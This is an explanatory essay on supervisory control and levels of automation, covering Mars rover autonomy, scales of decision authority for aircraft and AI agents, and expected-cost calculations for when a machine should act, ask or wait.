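# How much decision authority to give automated systems, and the anxiety of the people they act for

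## What it means to supervise a machine that decides

In aircraft, power stations, factories and spacecraft, computers now do much of the work that people once did by hand, and people supervise them. Since the mid-twentieth century, engineers and psychologists have studied how to divide decisions between people and computers, and how the division affects the people. Users of AI agents have recently begun to face the same problem. These agents are systems built on a language model that take actions, such as sending messages or running commands, as well as answer questions.

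The engineers who drive NASA's Perseverance rover across Mars supervise a machine that makes some of its own decisions. Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, and the radio delay over that distance makes it impossible to steer the rover with a joystick. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California plans each drive from satellite images, sometimes wearing 3D glasses to judge the terrain. According to JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes the Wheel’* (2021), the team signs off on a plan and transmits it, and the rover carries it out the following day. The drivers choose the waypoints, which are usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between them, a navigation program called AutoNav maps the ground ahead, identifies hazards and chooses a way around them without further direction from Earth.

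### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. In February 1983, the US National Research Council held a two-day workshop for nine specialists to discuss how to study it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the workshop. Its report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), gives a strict definition of supervisory control and a broad one.

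In the strict sense of supervision, one or more operators set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer "closes a control loop". Closing the loop means measuring the effect of one action and using the measurement to choose the next, as a thermostat does with a boiler. The broad sense also includes computers that never check their own results, such as a program that condenses many readings into one display or one that expands a short command into a long series of detailed movements.

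The strict sense matters more for the question of authority. In this sense, the computer responds to new information with "only blanket authorization" from the supervisor, who has approved a kind of action in advance and will not see each instance of it. The Perseverance rover driving under AutoNav is an example. The operator may be unable to tell which kind of system is running, because everything the operator sees and does passes through the computer.

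The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with supervising office staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. The more capable the staff, the less the supervisor has to be involved. At the simplest end of the range, Sheridan and Hennessy place a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reopen the closing doors. Relays control the doors, and the operator briefly overrides them.

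### The supervisor's cycle

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the operator's work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene, learn.

Planning means deciding what the computer will control and when it should shut down, and breaking the overall goal into smaller ones. Instructing means programming that plan into the computer. While the automatic process runs, the operator monitors it, checking that it is satisfactory and adjusting its set points (the target values that an automatic controller tries to hold) without taking over. When intervening, the operator interrupts the automatic control to stop one task and start another, deal with an emergency, or do maintenance and repair. Learning means drawing lessons from all this that improve the next plan. Sheridan's later version, in *Automation*, adds a sixth step, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening.

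The rover teams offer a good example of the last step. Early in the mission of Perseverance's predecessor, Curiosity, small sharp rocks began punching holes in the rover's wheels, and its version of AutoNav did not steer around them. The project manager, Jennifer Trosper, said Curiosity could not use the program because of wheel wear. Perseverance went to Mars with redesigned wheels and better hazard detection.

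These steps run at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other within moments, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons reach the planning stage later still. Nobody on Earth can adjust the rover's course on Mars mid-turn, so the engineers had to give the fast loop of monitoring and adjustment to the onboard computer or else drive very short distances.

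More recently, a computer has also done part of the planning. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints that generative AI had chosen. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the engineers used Anthropic's Claude models to analyse orbital images and slope data, identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and plot a continuous path among them. Human planners normally do this work.

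The operator's remaining work comes in bursts and involves more thinking than skilled movement. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the operator is also the backup when the automation fails or meets something its designers did not foresee. So the operator does least when things go well and has to make the hardest decisions, with the least certainty, when they do not.

### Capability, authority, the power to stop, and responsibility

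Arguments about automation often conflate four separate facts: which actions a machine can perform (its capabilities), which of those actions it has the right to choose and have carried out (its decision authority), whether anyone has the power to stop it, and who answers for the result.

The Perseverance rover could be capable of driving further without having the authority to do so. Small errors in its estimate of its own position add up over a long drive, until the estimate can be off by as much as 35 metres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* explains that the rover might then end its drive early, in case it was too near dangerous ground, and wait for people to work out where it was and tell it to "keep going". That could take a day or more. The wheels and cameras still worked, and AutoNav could still have found a way round the next rock, but without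 a reliable position the rover did not have permission to continue. It can now locate itself by comparing its own panorama with orbital images, and NASA reports that the team can therefore command drives of potentially unlimited distance. The new capability makes it reasonable to give the rover more authority, but the engineers still decide how far to send it.

On the AI-planned drives, the AI could plan a route but had no authority to have the rover follow it. The AI chose the waypoints, and engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars.

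Authority does not always go to whichever party is better at the job overall. Sheridan and Hennessy describe nuclear plants of the early 1980s in which automatic systems responded to extreme abnormalities by inserting boron rods or injecting coolant at high pressure, while operators managed less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Yet they also report a general belief that humans were far better than any computer at handling unusual circumstances. Presumably the designers valued speed over judgment in the worst cases.

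The power to stop a machine depends on timing as well as on rank. The lift operator's button works at once, but a signal to the rover takes about twenty minutes. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the rover has already acted on the previous instruction by the time a new one arrives. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control as having enough influence over a situation that it develops, or stays, the way one prefers. Weaker influence does not count as control. Although nobody on Earth outranks the rover's drivers, by this standard they control its route but have almost no control over its next metre.

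People can be responsible for an outcome even after losing the power to prevent it. Flemisch and colleagues take an example from the philosophy of moral responsibility. A driver who is too drunk to see or steer properly causes an accident. The driver could not have done otherwise at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame for choosing to drink while knowing that a drive lay ahead. Something similar holds for people who plan and approve an automatic process. In 2009 Spirit, an older Mars rover, sank into soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it, as R&D World recounts. When that happens, the people who chose the route, approved it or built the software have to answer for it, not the rover, even if no one could have intervened as the wheels sank.

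It is harder to decide how to share the blame among those people. Sheridan and Hennessy ask whether the operator, the computer or the designers of the decision system should be responsible for its performance, but leave the question open. They describe two bad ways an operator can respond when a computer supplies an answer, whether as a command, a probability or advice. The operator can reject it, perhaps by finding or inventing grounds to think the system unreliable, or give up the decision altogether because the consequences of a wrong override would be too serious. Both problems get worse if the operator cannot see how the computer reached its answer. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that if people are to answer for their own decisions, designers should use computer intelligence less to recommend solutions and more to help the operator reach one. This is sensible, but it helps little where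 the machine has to act before a person can finish thinking.

### Operator anxiety

A person who answers for a machine's actions without choosing each of them has reason to be uneasy. Operator anxiety is apprehension about what the machine is doing, or will do, in one's name. It differs from a nervous passenger's fear of what an aircraft might do, because the passenger will not have to explain what the aircraft did.

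Three other conditions look like anxiety and often occur in the same control room. One is low trust. Trust is the operator's expectation that the machine will do what is needed, and an operator can lack it without being anxious. Sheridan and Hennessy consider it a robust finding that people come to discount or ignore an alarm that is often false. Someone who silences such an alarm for the tenth time in a shift does not trust it but may be calm. This may be partly because the alarm, though useless, is predictable. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish two sides of trust, whether the operator can predict what will happen and whether the operator would welcome it, and they remark that people who cannot avoid trouble would at least like to see it coming.

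Workload is the effort that a task demands. Sheridan and Hennessy conjecture that it rises with the number of translations an operator has to make, from a signal to its meaning or from a rule to an action. A plant operator who is working through a long start-up checklist and converting readings at every line may be close to the limit while knowing exactly what the automatic controllers will do next. On a quiet night, the same operator might have no tasks and still wonder what the controllers will do.

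General stress need not involve the machine. An operator who has been up all night with a sick child would start a shift under strain even if there were no automated system to supervise.

These conditions reinforce one another, and an operator can have all of them at once. It still helps to distinguish them, because an operator's behaviour alone doesn't show which are present. Sheridan and Hennessy list several reasons why an operator might interfere with an automatic process too often: the system has failed before and the operator distrusts it, the operator doesn't understand what it will do if left alone, or the operator just likes to be involved. In each case an observer sees the operator repeatedly adjusting the controls, and these constant corrections can make the process unstable. Only the second reason comes close to anxiety, and it describes a gap in knowledge, which may or may not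 make the operator anxious. Counting interventions is therefore a poor way to measure anxiety.

### Sheridan's two questions

Sheridan raised both the matter of authority and the matter of anxiety in a lecture on robots that work at a distance from their human supervisors. The text is available as Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, but the lecture is much older: Butera (2020), in *Back to the future*, which introduces the republished version, places it at a conference in Venice in October 1988. (The forty-five years of the title end in 1985. The lecture cannot date from then, since Sheridan mentions the Chernobyl accident and the shooting down of a civilian aircraft over the Persian Gulf.)

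His first question was how much to trust such a robot, or "how far to let it go". He asked it after setting out a series of arrangements that runs from a human doing the whole task to a machine that acts and ignores the human. His second point was a warning that the operator may not understand what the machine is planning to do next, and may therefore be "mystified and anxious". He included this in a longer list of ways these machines might alienate the people who work with them. He was an experienced engineer describing what he expected, and he cited no experiment. Only measurement can settle whether he was right, for whom and how strongly the effect holds.

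Sheridan also noticed that artificial intelligence researchers were trying to "encroach on" the human's planning role, and he supposed that the last job left to people might be deciding what is good. The Mars drives of December 2025 were a partial step in that direction, because software picked the waypoints while people still judged what was worth driving to.

He wanted society to judge any mix of human and machine by what it produces and by whether it satisfies the aspirations of the people who work in it. Those two standards can conflict. A rule that makes a rover stop whenever its position is uncertain may spare its drivers some worry, but they can lose a day of driving each time.

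## Scales for how much a machine may decide

The series of arrangements in Sheridan's lecture goes back to his work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms for jobs such as searching and recovering objects. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed a scale of levels to counter the idea, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not.

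### Ten levels of automation

A level of automation is one step on a scale of how much a machine may decide. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists ten levels. The right-hand column of the table follows from the definitions.

| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
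| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The action goes ahead and the human hears of it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The action goes ahead and the human does not hear of it |
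| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The action goes ahead and the human may or may not hear of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The action goes ahead, and would have done so over an objection |

From level 2 to level 4, the computer gives advice. Its influence grows as it offers fewer options, since a controller who sees three may never think of a fourth. But a person still has to choose an option and put it into action, so decision authority stays with the human.

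At level 5, the computer can now carry out the action itself, but only if the human approves. The human has less work but also less choice, because they only accept or reject a proposed action instead of deciding what to do. If the operator is asleep, busy or cut off from the system, the computer can't act.

At level 6, the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time, so an absent operator stops nothing. The step from level 5, where the computer needs approval, seems to me the largest on the scale because silence now permits the action. How much authority the human keeps depends on the length of the veto window. A plant operator with ten minutes can check the readings and object, but one with two seconds can do little more than watch, which makes the arrangement effectively level 7. Whether approval or a veto window is better depends on how the harm of a wrong action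 compares with the harm of a missed one.

Above level 6, the human mostly loses information. At level 7 the computer always reports what it did, so the operator can undo whatever is still reversible and change the instructions for next time. At level 8 the operator has to remember to ask. At level 9 the computer chooses what to report, so a quiet shift could mean that nothing happened or that the computer judged none of it worth mentioning. The human's objections stop counting altogether only at level 10. The definitions don't specify whether anyone can switch the machine off, so this may be possible with one level 8 system and impossible with another.

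On this scale, the Perseverance rover is at about level 7 when it steers around a rock, since it acts and the team on Earth hears about it later. The AI that chose waypoints for the drives of December 2025 was closer to level 4, because engineers checked its route and sent the commands themselves.

The ten levels therefore combine how many options the human sees, whose consent an action needs and what the human learns afterwards. These can vary independently. A program could ask for approval of every action and still describe each one so vaguely that the approval means little. The National Research Council cautioned that the levels are qualitative and "not intended to be dimensional, ordinal representations", so a higher level doesn't always give the machine more authority.

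Other versions of the scale have fewer steps. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) lists nine, leaving out the level at which the computer decides whether to inform the human. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a five-step scale, published by Endsley and Kiris in 1995, in which "consensual" artificial intelligence acts if the human concurs and "monitored" artificial intelligence acts unless the human vetoes. Both versions treat approval and veto as separate levels.

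### Four stages of a task

A single level of automation cannot show which part of a job is automated. A radar that detects nearby aircraft and an autopilot that turns away from them, for example, automate different parts of the same job. Sheridan returned to this problem in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. As Gawron summarizes their model, automation can apply to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set a separate level for each. The ten levels in the table describe the choice of action.

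Levels for automating information are less strictly defined. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had proposed judging information systems by six features. One is filtering, such as highlighting the two aircraft most likely to come into conflict and graying out or hiding the rest. Another is transformation, such as turning position, heading and speed into an estimated time to contact. Automation at this stage can affect the outcome even when the machine has no authority to act, because controllers cannot respond to an aircraft the display has hidden.

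Consider a system that keeps airliners from flying into the ground. Its computer compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and sounds a caution, then an urgent "Pull up", if the flight path looks dangerous. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) described plans for an automatic recovery that would follow these warnings. Don Bateman, an engineer at Honeywell, said the system would wait at least six to nine seconds after the "Pull up" alarm, perhaps longer, and then pull the aircraft up. The two designs have these profiles:

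| Stage | Warnings only | Warnings and automatic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the computer tracks position and terrain | The same |
| Analysing it | High: the computer predicts a collision and grades the danger | The same |
| Choosing an action | Level 4: the computer suggests one manoeuvre | Close to level 6: the manoeuvre goes ahead if the crew do not respond in time |
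| Carrying it out | Manual: a pilot pulls up | Automatic |

The crew would hear the same alarms in either aircraft, and the computer would know exactly as much. All the additional authority comes in the last two stages. (The match with level 6 is imperfect. The alarm invites the pilots to fly the manoeuvre themselves, whereas a true veto window invites them to refuse it.)

A profile also helps show why the same computer may be good enough to warn pilots but not to recover the aircraft automatically. Pilots can look out of the window and ignore a false warning, but a false recovery moves the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that automatic recovery would need a level of reliability that other cockpit warning systems had not yet reached.

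The National Research Council's general rule is that the more uncertain and risky an action's consequences are, the lower the level of automation should be for choosing it. A computer might safely decide to hand an aircraft over to the next controller, because the results are predictable. The results of an instruction to a pilot are less predictable, since the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply.

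### Two scales for AI agents

Developers of AI agents now face similar choices. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a scale based on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they ask the same agent, with the same tools, five times to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

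A user acting as an operator plans and does most of the research, while the agent suggests search queries, summarizes reports on request and completes lines of code. (Engineers use "operator" more broadly, for anyone who supervises a machine.) A collaborator edits the agent's plan, does some of the work and can take over the agent's share at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the research. The user can pause it, comment and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.

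An approver sees the plan, but the agent does not ask for comments on it. The agent contacts the approver only if it is stuck, needs something like a password, or has reached a consequential action that requires a sign-off. An observer can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise influence the work.

Approval means less here than on the older scale. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, the human approves each action, while Feng's approver is asked about a few and the agent decides the rest, including which dataset to download and analyse. A buyer who reads that an agent "requires approval" would need to know which actions require it. Feng and colleagues also point out that adjacent levels may carry similar risks. An agent that can earn money on its own after one click of approval is not much safer than one that needs no click.

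"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then gradually add user involvement until it succeeded often enough. This test is hard to reconcile with the paper's scale, which treats autonomy as separate from capability, because the amount of help an agent needs depends heavily on how capable it is.

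Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, in *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), give every system separate levels for capability, from C1 to C5, and allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5.

| | What the agent can do (C) | What it may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Perform one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people take all the actions |
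| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Carry out a series of steps under supervision, with approval, a way back or another safeguard |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each action |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Act within policies that people set beforehand, without routine intervention |

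An agent's capability limits its permission level, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. Reviewers then assess the risk and, if necessary, lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the application before using it.

ExxonMobil applied this to two systems and gave each one level less authority than its capability would allow. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can pursue the whole goal by itself (C4), but a person supervises it and approves consequential steps (A3), because a careless repair could corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could complete such tasks under supervision (C3) but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can undo the installation of wrong-sized equipment deep in a well.

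These cases show that a company can use the framework, but not that the settings it chose were right, because Zheng and colleagues report no comparison with other settings. The ceiling is also debatable, since people let a thermostat, which has almost no capability, run a boiler for years without approving anything. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable agent can work autonomously if its task is simple and well defined.

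### The dispute over levels

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, disagree about whether such scales are worth keeping. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop them, opened a journal's special issue by critically examining their assumptions, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning (2017) replied in *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design* that Kaber had not gone far enough.

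Jamieson and Skraaning first object that levels of automation do not predict how people will perform in complex work. Most of the experiments that support such predictions used students doing laboratory tasks, and the pair found little sign of the expected effects in the few studies of professionals. They suspect that the concept itself is faulty, in which case more data would not help.

They also doubt that levels help designers. Several airlines' policies at first defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately and in different combinations, which do not form a hierarchy. The airlines later revised their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

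Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil-drilling company Schlumberger, said a technical group had been reviewing the levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone at the workshop found them useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is harder to dismiss because they had tried the idea in daily operation.

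Levels of automation are meant to answer how much of a task to hand over to a machine. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, who study teamwork between people and robots, object that this question assumes the human and the machine can work separately once someone has divided the job. They propose designing for interdependence, which means working out what each needs from the other while both are working. A robot that can cross a room by itself may still do better if a person can warn it about a wet floor. For that, the person has to see what the robot is doing, anticipate its next move and redirect it. A designer who only adjusted the robot's level of automation might not make any of this possible.

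In a 2020 text on the STS Roundtable site, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions. He argues that a one-dimensional scale covers only cases in which more automation means less human control. A camera that focuses and sets the exposure automatically, for example, still lets the photographer decide what to photograph and when.

Kaber accepted much of the criticism, including that experiments had produced inconsistent results. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he defended levels as handy and argued that researchers should be reluctant to discard the best thing they can offer designers before they have a replacement. He cited the scale for automated cars from SAE International, an engineering standards body, as evidence that practitioners find levels useful. He proposed addressing the criticism by adding more detail to the levels. In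 *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) still treats levels as a basis for early design and calls for descriptions of how people respond to each one, which researchers could use to build more detailed frameworks.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep relying on a theory that fails to predict. They are right about prediction, and a finer scale will not help if the underlying concept is wrong. But the scale can still be used to describe authority. If an engineer tells a colleague that a system has a veto window, the colleague can check that claim, even if neither knows how well the crew will use the window. Sheridan seems to have wanted little more than this. He writes in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original paper was never meant to guide design, and Shneiderman quotes him as surprised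 that people had taken the levels so seriously.

### What a single number leaves out

Even as a description, a level is incomplete because it leaves out scope, the range of things the machine may affect. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision but has access only to a calculator. It is highly autonomous on their scale but could hardly hurt anyone. An agent with the same rating and access to a company's bank account could do much more harm. Zheng and colleagues build scope into their permission levels, from a single task at A1 to the whole organization at A5, but this makes it hard to describe an agent with complete freedom over something small.

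Reversibility matters just as much. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical process. Their own drilling-data system shows that the distinction can be hard to draw. They call its repairs reversible but warn that a bad repair could lower the quality of the data without anyone noticing, in which case nobody would know to reverse it.

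An operator can also vary how long a machine has authority, letting it act once, for the next hour, or until further notice. According to Gawron, some aircraft operators recognize just three levels of automation: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer engaged for hours. Duration is a large part of the difference between the last two.

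Finally, a level does not show who can change it. Sheridan distinguishes adaptable automation, whose settings a human has to change, from adaptive automation, which adjusts itself in response to measurements such as altitude or traffic. In 2014 he considered almost all aviation automation adaptable. But people can change an adaptable system's settings without realizing it. Before Asiana Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in 2013, one of its pilots moved the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that does not control airspeed. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor the observer in the cockpit noticed the change.

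## Working out whether the human or the machine should decide

A level of automation describes how a human and a machine divide authority, but not whether that division is good. An engineer can compare the options for a particular decision by calculating how much loss each would cause on average. This method comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, and needs only simple algebra.

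### What acting, waiting and asking cost

Suppose a computer at a chemical plant detects signs of a leak. It could close a valve, leave the valve open, or ask the operator for approval to close it. Comparing these options requires six quantities, for which this example uses invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability of a real leak, so that the valve should close | 0.3 |
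| M | Cost of a miss: the valve stays open during a leak | 100 |
| F | Cost of a false action: the valve closes when there is no leak | 10 |
| c | Cost of asking, mainly the interruption | 1 |
| a | Chance that the operator approves a needed action in time | 0.9 |
| r | Chance that the operator refuses an unneeded action | 0.9 |

The costs can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one throughout. Correct decisions cost nothing.

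If the computer closes the valve by itself, it does harm only when there is no leak, so the average harm is (1 − p)F = 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the valve stays open, harm occurs only when there is a leak, so the average harm is pM = 0.3 × 100 = 30.

The expected loss from asking has three parts. The interruption always adds c. If there is a leak, the operator may fail to approve in time, which adds p(1 − a)M. If there is no leak, the operator may approve by mistake, which adds (1 − p)(1 − r)F. The total is 1 + 3 + 0.7 = 4.7, so the computer should ask.

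If nobody is available to ask, the choice is between acting and refraining. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM. Adding pF to both sides turns this into F < p(F + M), so the machine should act when p is greater than a threshold:

p* = F/(F + M)

Here the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. At a 30% probability of a leak, the computer should close the valve even though there is probably no leak, because a miss would be ten times as bad as a false action.

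Two changes to the example show what the result depends on. In the first, the operator has so little time that only half of the needed approvals arrive soon enough. In the second, the operator has enough time again, but closing the valve would permanently ruin expensive equipment.

| Case | Machine acts | Nobody acts | Machine asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 7 | 30 | **4.7** |
| Time pressure (a = 0.5) | **7** | 30 | 16.7 |
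| Irreversible action (F = 100) | 70 | 30 | **11** |

Under time pressure the machine should act, because late approvals would do more harm than occasionally closing the valve by mistake. Asking would be worthwhile only if the operator approved at least 82% of needed actions in time. When the action is irreversible, asking is by far the best option, and if the machine cannot ask, it should leave the valve alone.

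The same formulas show how much certainty the machine needs before it stops asking. With the original values, asking is the best option for any probability between about 2% and 42%. Time pressure narrows that range to between 4% and 14%, and the irreversible action widens it to between 11% and 89%.

In practice, a and c vary with the operator's workload. An overloaded operator answers late and loses more from each interruption. William Rouse, an engineer who studied computer aids for pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, pointed out that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. Asking the operator is therefore likely to work worst when the operator most needs help.

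The probability p can also be lower than it seems. Suppose there is a leak in one of every 1,000 readings, and the detector catches 99% of leaks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other readings. In 100,000 readings, it will detect 99 of the 100 leaks and raise 999 false alarms. After an alarm, the probability of a leak is 99/1,098, or 9.0%. That is just below the 9.1% threshold, so an alarm from even this detector would not justify closing the valve without asking.

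A similar calculation can compare a human and a machine that do the same job. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for deciding which of them should detect failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. The one that is right more often can still be the worse choice, for example if a human raises fewer false alarms than the machine but misses more of the failures that matter.

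### Approval or a veto window

A machine that refers a decision to a human also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. Approval and a veto window differ only in this case, since a yes or a no has the same effect under both. If the human doesn't respond, the machine does nothing under approval, with an average loss of pM, and acts under a veto window, with an average loss of (1 − p)F. These are the same two losses that gave the threshold for acting, so the veto window is better exactly when p exceeds p*.

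Suppose the plant operator fails to answer 40% of the time and, when they do answer, makes the right choice 90% of the time. With the original costs, the average cost is 15.2 for approval and 6.0 for a veto window. The veto window is also slightly better than letting the machine act without asking, which costs 7, because the operator still stops some false closures. If the action is irreversible, approval is better than a veto window, with an average cost of 19 compared with 35.

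This derivation assumes that silence reveals nothing about whether the action is a good idea, but sometimes it might. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Toshiyuki Inagaki (2005), a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, imagines a car that helps to steer, detects that the driver has stopped doing much of the steering, and tells him, "You seem to be bored." The driver may say nothing because he disagrees, or because he is too drowsy to catch the message.

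p should therefore be the probability that the action is needed *given that the human has not answered*. If plant operators mostly ignored requests they thought mistaken, the probability of a leak among the ignored requests might be 5% instead of 30%. This is below the threshold, so requiring approval would be better. If they mostly missed requests during emergencies, silence would be a reason to act. The derivation also assumes that people give the same answers under both arrangements, but someone who knows that silence permits an action might watch more closely.

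In 1997, Inagaki and two colleagues proposed a "level 6.5" for emergencies that leave no time even for a veto. At this level, the machine tells the human what it is going to do and does it. In the expected-cost comparison, this is the same as acting alone, but the announcement is meant to avoid surprising the operator.

### Software that acts, asks or waits

In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this reasoning to office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes his program LookOut, which helped people arrange meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Its developers had trained it on about 500 messages that called for scheduling and 500 that did not. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was middling, and opened the calendar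 and filled in a draft appointment if it was high.

Horvitz uses utilities, which measure how good an outcome is, instead of costs, but the two formulations are equivalent. He assigns a utility to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does not act, and the user wants the service or does not. M is the utility lost by not acting when the user wants the service, and F is the utility lost by acting when the user does not. Acting and not acting are equally good when the probability that the user wants the service is F/(F + M), which Horvitz also calls p*.

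He then adds the option of asking. If the user doesn't want the action, asking usually bothers them less than acting would, but if they do want it, asking is less helpful than acting. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. In the valve example, these are the 2% and 42% already calculated.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar is more of a nuisance, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants it before acting. A larger screen lowers the threshold because the calendar covers less of the user's work. The threshold also falls if the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

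LookOut treated silence as a no. It waited for an answer, longer if the user probably wanted the service, and if none came, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Under the rule for veto windows, it should have gone ahead whenever the probability that the user wanted the service was above p*. But someone who ignores an offer to schedule a meeting probably isn't interested, so Horvitz's choice seems reasonable.

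Horvitz also recommends doing less when the program is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing. A plant computer might similarly reduce the flow through a valve before closing it completely. Reducing the harm a mistake would do can be easier than improving the estimate of p, but the simple choice between acting, refraining and asking doesn't include this option. The calculation explains LookOut's design, but Horvitz does not report a test of whether users were better off with these thresholds than with a simpler rule.

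### Rejecting a take-off

Inagaki analysed a decision with much higher stakes and much less time. An engine fails as an aircraft accelerates along the runway, and the crew must either stop or take off on the remaining power and then make an emergency landing. The standard rule is that they should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it is at or above it. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

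The rule is simple but hard to apply, because the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin slowing the aircraft, according to Inagaki (2003) in *Adaptive Automation*. When Inagaki published the analysis in 2000, there were reports every year of crews who had stopped when they should not have and run off the end of the runway.

His model allows for errors by both human and machine. The engine sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can hesitate without deciding whether the alert is true, or can misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. Inagaki then calculates the expected loss once an alert has sounded, first with the human in charge and then with the computer.

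In the model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

This resembles the valve example under time pressure. A pilot who would decide correctly given five seconds has a low value of a when only one second remains. The computer can therefore be the better choice near V1, even if a pilot with time to think would understand the situation better.

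The result conflicts with a principle of human-centred automation, that a human must always have the final authority. Inagaki had already challenged this principle for the supervision of large, complex systems. *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) included people's distrust of computerized warnings in the calculation and concluded that responsibility should shift with the situation. These proofs about models show that always giving a human the final authority can lead to worse outcomes under the stated assumptions, but an airline would need realistic error rates to know at what speed, if any, a particular aircraft should take over.

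Inagaki also considered how to keep the pilot in charge. The message "Engine failure" means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, and the pilot has to work out which applies. A display could instead show "Go" or "Abort". Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (1999) and found it more effective than the conventional caution. But a correct "Abort" becomes dangerous advice within moments if the pilot is slow to follow it. Inagaki reports that decisions were more accurate when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer than when only the display was improved.

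### Warning a driver or taking over

A driver may have even less time and usually has much less training. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability theory to argue for letting the machine initiate the transfer of control. They compare warning a driver with acting in the driver's place.

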